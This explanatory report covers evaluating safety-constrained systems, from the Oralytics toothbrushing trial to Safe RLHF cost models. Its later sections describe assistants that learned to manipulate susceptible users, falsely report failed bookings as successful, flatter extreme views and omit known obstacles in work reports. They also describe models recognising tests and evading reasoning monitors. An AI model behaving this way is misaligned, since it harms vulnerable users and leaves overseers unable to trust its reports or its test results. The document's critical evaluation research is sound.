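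Subgroup checks are essential when everyone shares one model, because the largest group has the most influence on it. But finding no harm in a small group is weak evidence of safety, and the people who do badly may not belong to any obvious group. When Gullapalli and colleagues applied adaptive timing to the first trial's data, it worked worse than the original times for one person with very irregular habits, and they found no clear link between age, gender, race or ethnicity and how much people benefited.

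### Changing people and late harms

Prompts lose their novelty and doctors get used to approving good doses, so evaluators should break results down by how long each person has used the system as well as by calendar date. In a trial like Oralytics, where new people joined every two weeks, a monthly average mixes beginners with people who are nearly finished.

Earlier actions can also affect later comparisons. Suppose a prompt adds 10 seconds to the next brushing, but the annoyance takes 2 seconds off each of the six after that. If the algorithm decides at random each time, the delayed losses affect brushings with and without a new prompt equally. Researchers comparing the two would see a gain of 10 seconds and conclude that prompts work, although each prompt reduces total brushing time by 2 seconds (10 − 12 = −2).

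Assigning each person to one policy for the entire trial avoids this problem, and the Oralytics follow-up does so by giving coaching to only one group. On a video platform this may not be enough, because people share videos with friends in the other group and creators adapt their videos to whatever the new policy promotes. Testing in separate regions would reduce this spillover but leave fewer independent units to compare.

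Some harms appear only after the trial. A person who comes to rely on prompts might brush less once the prompts stop, and a trial that ends on the last day of prompting would record only the benefit. The toothbrush could keep recording for a few more months if participants consent. A recommender test should also follow up people who have left the platform.

### Is it acceptable to experiment on the public?

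In medicine, people have to agree to take part first. UCLA's ethics board approved the Oralytics protocol and consent procedures, and the trial excluded anyone unwilling to share toothbrushing data for 10 weeks. According to the trial's public registration, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, prompts would become more likely if the data suggested that they helped, and less likely if they didn't. Clinical trials can also have a board that monitors participants' safety.

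Companies usually test changes to consumer products under their general terms of service. Few users know which test they are in, and the company that profits from a change also decides what counts as harm. Defenders of this practice mainly argue that products change all the time anyway, and that testing a change on 1% of users exposes fewer people than releasing it to everyone untested. They also argue that asking permission for every minor change, such as a new button colour, would be pointless.

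That defence works for tests of button colours, but it is much weaker for a policy that learns what keeps each person watching, because the policy may find people's weaknesses without anyone intending it to. The risk depends on what the policy can do to someone, not on whether the experiment takes place in an app or a clinic. If a live test could plausibly affect sleep, mood, money or health, users should have to opt in, and someone outside the product team should have the power to stop it.

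Consent to a learning system is difficult because nobody can describe a policy that doesn't exist yet. A team can, however, describe the limits on the system's actions. Oralytics participants could understand that the worst the algorithm could do was send an unhelpful prompt or fail to send a useful one. A patient can also agree to "The system may change your insulin by up to two units a day, and a doctor will check", but "The system will learn what works for you" is too vague because it could cover almost anything.

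People also need to be able to withdraw, and the consent form should explain what happens to their data when they do. If the model is shared, their past behaviour may still influence how the system treats others. Bystanders, such as people walking past a Waymo car, haven't agreed to take part and can't withdraw, so a public regulator has to give them the protection that consent gives patients in a clinic.

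## Testing chat assistants trained under constraints

Unlike the toothbrushing algorithm, a chat assistant can write anything, so nobody can list its unsafe actions in advance. To train one under a cost budget, developers have to learn the cost function from people's judgments, so the evaluator has to test that function as well as the assistant.

### How Safe RLHF works

Developers commonly train assistants with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, a *reward model* learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the assistant learns to write replies that get high scores from the reward model. With a single score, a very helpful answer to a dangerous question can come out ahead. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, gave harm a score and a limit of its own:

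1. Crowdworkers label each reply safe or unsafe. A reply is safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.
2. They rank replies to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer wins the first ranking and a refusal wins the second.
3. A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings.
4. A *cost model* learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. The labels fix its zero point, so a positive score means unsafe and a negative one means safe.
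5. Reinforcement learning raises the reward while a Lagrange multiplier holds down the cost.

Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as a limit on every reply. Because that is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they replaced it with a limit on the average:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(y,x)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(y,x)\big]+d\le 0$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, θ stands for the assistant's adjustable weights, and R and C are the scores from the two models. A larger d makes this limit stricter, unlike a larger budget in the earlier formulas.

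The training algorithm is PPO-Lagrangian, which Ray and colleagues had tested on simulated robots. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to images, gives the update for the multiplier as

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

where α is a step size and J_C is estimated from a moving average of the cost model's scores. If λ is 1, α is 0.1 and J_C is 2, λ rises to about 1.22. If λ has already fallen to 0.01, the same excess cost raises it by only 0.2%, so the penalty can be slow to return after a long safe period.

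### What models and people found

Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, a small open model, through three rounds of this training. Before the second and third rounds, they searched for prompts that still produced harmful replies and added them to the training set.

On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers flagged 53.08% of the original model's replies as harmful, and 2.45% of the final model's. Human raters also compared the models' replies directly. In Elo ratings based on these comparisons, the final model gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons with the original. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268 points. The model improved on both measures under both judges, but the larger gain was in helpfulness with human raters and in harmlessness with GPT-4.

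Judging helpfulness and safety separately also made the labels more consistent. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

These results are good evidence that the method made a fairly unsafe model much safer on dangerous prompts, but weaker evidence about harms the designers didn't think of. The project's own crowdworkers supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts. If they used the same 14 categories each time, a harm outside those categories would be missing from both.

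Later methods mostly change how the constraint works. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off while the model generates a reply, without changing its weights. It also describes SafeDPO (2025), which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning, and RAD (2026), which constrains the whole distribution of costs. RAD's approach is promising for rare harms, which an average can hide, but no form of constraint helps if the cost scores are wrong.

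### When the training target is also the measuring instrument

*BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier paper on the same kind of labels, reports that Safe RLHF made Alpaca-7B's replies less harmful, based on a drop in scores from a cost model. Training was designed to lower those scores, so the drop shows that the optimisation worked but is much weaker evidence that people would find the replies safer.

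Suppose an evaluator collects 1,000 replies from a trained assistant, and the limit on the average cost is 0.

| Replies | Human raters' verdict | Average cost score | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 970 | Harmless | −4 | −3,880 |
| 10 | Harmful | +5 | +50 |
| 20 | Harmful | −3 | −60 |
| 1,000 | 3% harmful | −3.89 | −3,890 |

The assistant passes easily, although 3% of its replies are harmful. With a million replies a day, that would be 30,000 harmful ones.

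Averaging is part of the problem. If the cost model had flagged all 30 harmful replies and scored each at +5, the average would still be −3.73. At similar scores, the average would reach the limit only once 44% of replies were harmful.

The other part is the 20 harmful replies that the cost model scores as safe, which further training has no reason to remove.

Counting the replies with positive scores would avoid the averaging problem, but it would find at most 10 of the 30 and add false alarms. The cost model that Dai and colleagues used for evaluation classified 85.83% of replies correctly, which isn't accurate enough to measure a harm rate of 2%. If it were equally accurate on safe and unsafe replies, and 2.45% of replies were harmful, it would flag about 16% of them, and only about one flag in eight would be correct.

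### Independent measurement

The final judgment should come from people who did not label the training data, cannot see the cost scores, and can report harms outside the original categories. Several of them should read each reply, because Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers often disagreed. If they find 30 of 1,000 replies harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of harmful replies is roughly 2% to 4%.

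Chat assistants also need to be tested on fresh prompts, written or collected after training ends by people who haven't seen the training set. Dangerous prompts are useful for finding faults, but a harm rate for ordinary use has to be estimated from a sample of real user prompts.

A separate judge model can check far more replies than people can. It should have played no part in training, and people should check a random sample of the replies it passes as well as those it flags, because otherwise nobody will notice what it misses. Even a judge from another developer may miss the same problems as the cost model.

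An assistant that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer. The evaluator should therefore count refusals of harmless requests as well as harmful replies, and include requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Suppose one assistant gives harmful replies to 3% of risky prompts and refuses 2% of harmless ones, while another gives harmful replies to 1% and refuses 25%. The second is safer only if its refusals do little damage, and refusing to tell someone which medicines are dangerous to combine could cause an injury.

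### What a high-confidence bound covers

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) combines Safe RLHF with the Seldonian procedure described earlier. During training, the method adds a margin for uncertainty to the measured cost, which makes the model more likely to pass the final test. That test measures the average cost on prompts kept out of training.

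With an accepted failure rate of 10%, the new method returned no unsafe model in 30 trials. By the rule of three, this would be just enough to support a failure rate below 10% if the trials were independent, but they resampled the same data. In a separate comparison with one run at each limit, the new method met average-cost limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, while Safe RLHF met only the first three. GPT-4 also compared the two methods' replies to 100 new prompts, and rated the new method's reply more harmless in 46% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 29%, with the rest tied.

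The guarantee limits the average score from the learned cost model, not the share of replies that people would find harmful. The 1,000 replies in the example above would also pass this test. If their scores had a standard deviation of 2, the 95% upper bound on the average would be about −3.8.

Chittepu and colleagues also assume that prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in the test, and they acknowledge that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection. The distribution can also shift without any attempt at evasion, because different people start using the assistant. Suppose replies about self-harm have an average cost of +6 and all others have an average of −2. If 1% of prompts are about self-harm, the average across all replies is −1.92. If a crisis charity adopts the assistant and the share rises to 30%, the average becomes +0.4, which breaks the limit although the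 assistant hasn't changed.

Reporting results for each type of prompt would let the charity recalculate the average for its own users. The new average could still be wrong if those users ask about self-harm differently from the people in the test, as people in a crisis may.

### Learning to target susceptible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when an assistant learns from its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and trained it further without a cost budget. They used other language models to simulate the users.

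| Situation | What simulated users rewarded | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a problem, such as drug use | Support for what they wanted to do | To encourage it |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | To claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
| Asking whether to try something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
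| Asking about politics | Agreement | To agree with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. At first all the simulated users rewarded them, which is unrealistic for the conversations about personal problems, so the researchers repeated that experiment with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The assistant learned to give these users harmful encouragement and behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. On standard tests for toxicity and for *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear), it scored about the same as before training.

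The researchers tried two kinds of safeguard. Adding safety data, even as 75% of the training material, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved scores on the standard tests. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data with another language model worked better in some situations. For bookings, filtering stopped the assistant from lying about whether they had succeeded, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

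A limit on average cost would probably not have prevented the targeting, for the same reason that the average did not reveal the 20 users harmed every day in the earlier example. A per-person budget would catch it if the cost model detected the harm.

A random sample may include few or no susceptible users, so it is better for evaluators to give the assistant pairs of conversations that differ only in the user's background and compare the replies. They should include a much higher proportion of susceptible users than the population has, then reweight the results to estimate the overall rate.

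No real users took part in these experiments. Williams and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because targeting requires only a small minority of users to reward harmful replies. Their argument is persuasive about the incentive to target these users, but less so about how easily an assistant would find them. A language model wrote the clues to who was susceptible, and real people may give fewer. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and others, from the same year, in which RLHF led models to mislead human raters on factual and coding questions.

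Later results from commercial models resemble the booking problem. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. This doesn't show that user ratings caused the omissions, or that the models treat susceptible people differently.

### Why single replies are a poor test

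Dai and colleagues acknowledge that Safe RLHF covers only single exchanges. Real conversations can last for hours, and some harms develop only over many turns.

If an assistant gives a harmful answer to 1% of attempts, a persistent user who tries 50 phrasings of a request has about a 40% chance of getting one, assuming the attempts are independent. They probably aren't, because each reply becomes part of the context for the next, and an assistant that has complied once may do so again.

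Each reply to a distressed user might pass a safety check when judged alone. An assistant could sympathise with someone who believes their family is plotting against them, agree that one relative's behaviour sounds odd, and later help them write a message cutting off contact. A rater shown only the last exchange would see ordinary help with writing a message.

A confused user may not notice that something has gone wrong. A reply such as "Your flight is booked" looks harmless to a rater who can't see that the booking tool failed.

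Raters need the whole conversation and a record of what the assistant did outside it. The evaluator should measure the share of conversations with at least one harmful reply, record the turn at which each conversation's first harmful reply occurred, and have raters judge the overall effect separately.

Developers have begun to test longer exchanges. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists mental-health tests in which simulated users pressure the assistant. These tests can expose faults, but the tau-bench studies showed how much simulated customers can differ from real ones, and a person in crisis is probably harder to simulate than a customer returning a purchase. Clinicians who have worked with people in crisis could play some of the users.

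Tests can also start from real conversations. *How we measure alignment* describes how OpenAI takes conversations from actual use, removes identifying details, and has a new model continue from the same point. This preserves how people write, including their typing errors and abrupt changes of subject. The method is good for testing the next reply, but it has the same weakness as a replayed recording of a worker's hand, because nobody knows what the person would have written after a different answer.

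### Assistants that recognise a test

Language models can behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. This recognition is called *evaluation awareness*. According to the GPT-6.2 system card, which OpenAI published on November 17, 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra.

This directly threatens ecological validity. A test can look realistic to its designers but contain clues that the model picks up, such as invented data or an obstacle that seems too convenient. OpenAI warns that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. Replayed conversations also have this problem if the simulated tool responses are inconsistent.

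In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) tested whether six OpenAI models respected warnings when acting as coding agents, and compared the results with similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, contrary to the obvious worry that models behave better when tested. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use.

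Models' beliefs about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed they were being tested. Infobae reports that models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings. When they inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, they succeeded in only 22.8%, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. In a follow-up experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling models they were being evaluated made no significant difference, while telling them the right or wrong purpose moved success rates substantially in opposite directions.

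OpenAI reports that models with higher test scores also tended to do better in real use. The test was better at ranking models than at estimating their failure rates. This is one of the few direct comparisons between a safety test and actual use, but the test cases only approximately matched real ones, and coding agents are very different from assistants talking to distressed people.

Mowshowitz interprets the system card more pessimistically. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as its predecessor on most alignment tests, and he argues that if tests become more misleading with each generation, equal scores mean that safety is getting worse. Hsu and Arnesen's results weaken that inference, because their test made models look worse than they were. But a different test, or the same test on a different model, could err in the opposite direction.

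Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives only a minimum for how often it recognises a test, because it can do so without writing that down. The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, which makes low counts harder to trust. Evaluators of a constrained assistant should therefore compare how often it violates its constraints in tests and in matched conversations from actual use, have the same independent raters score both, and repeat the comparison for each new model.
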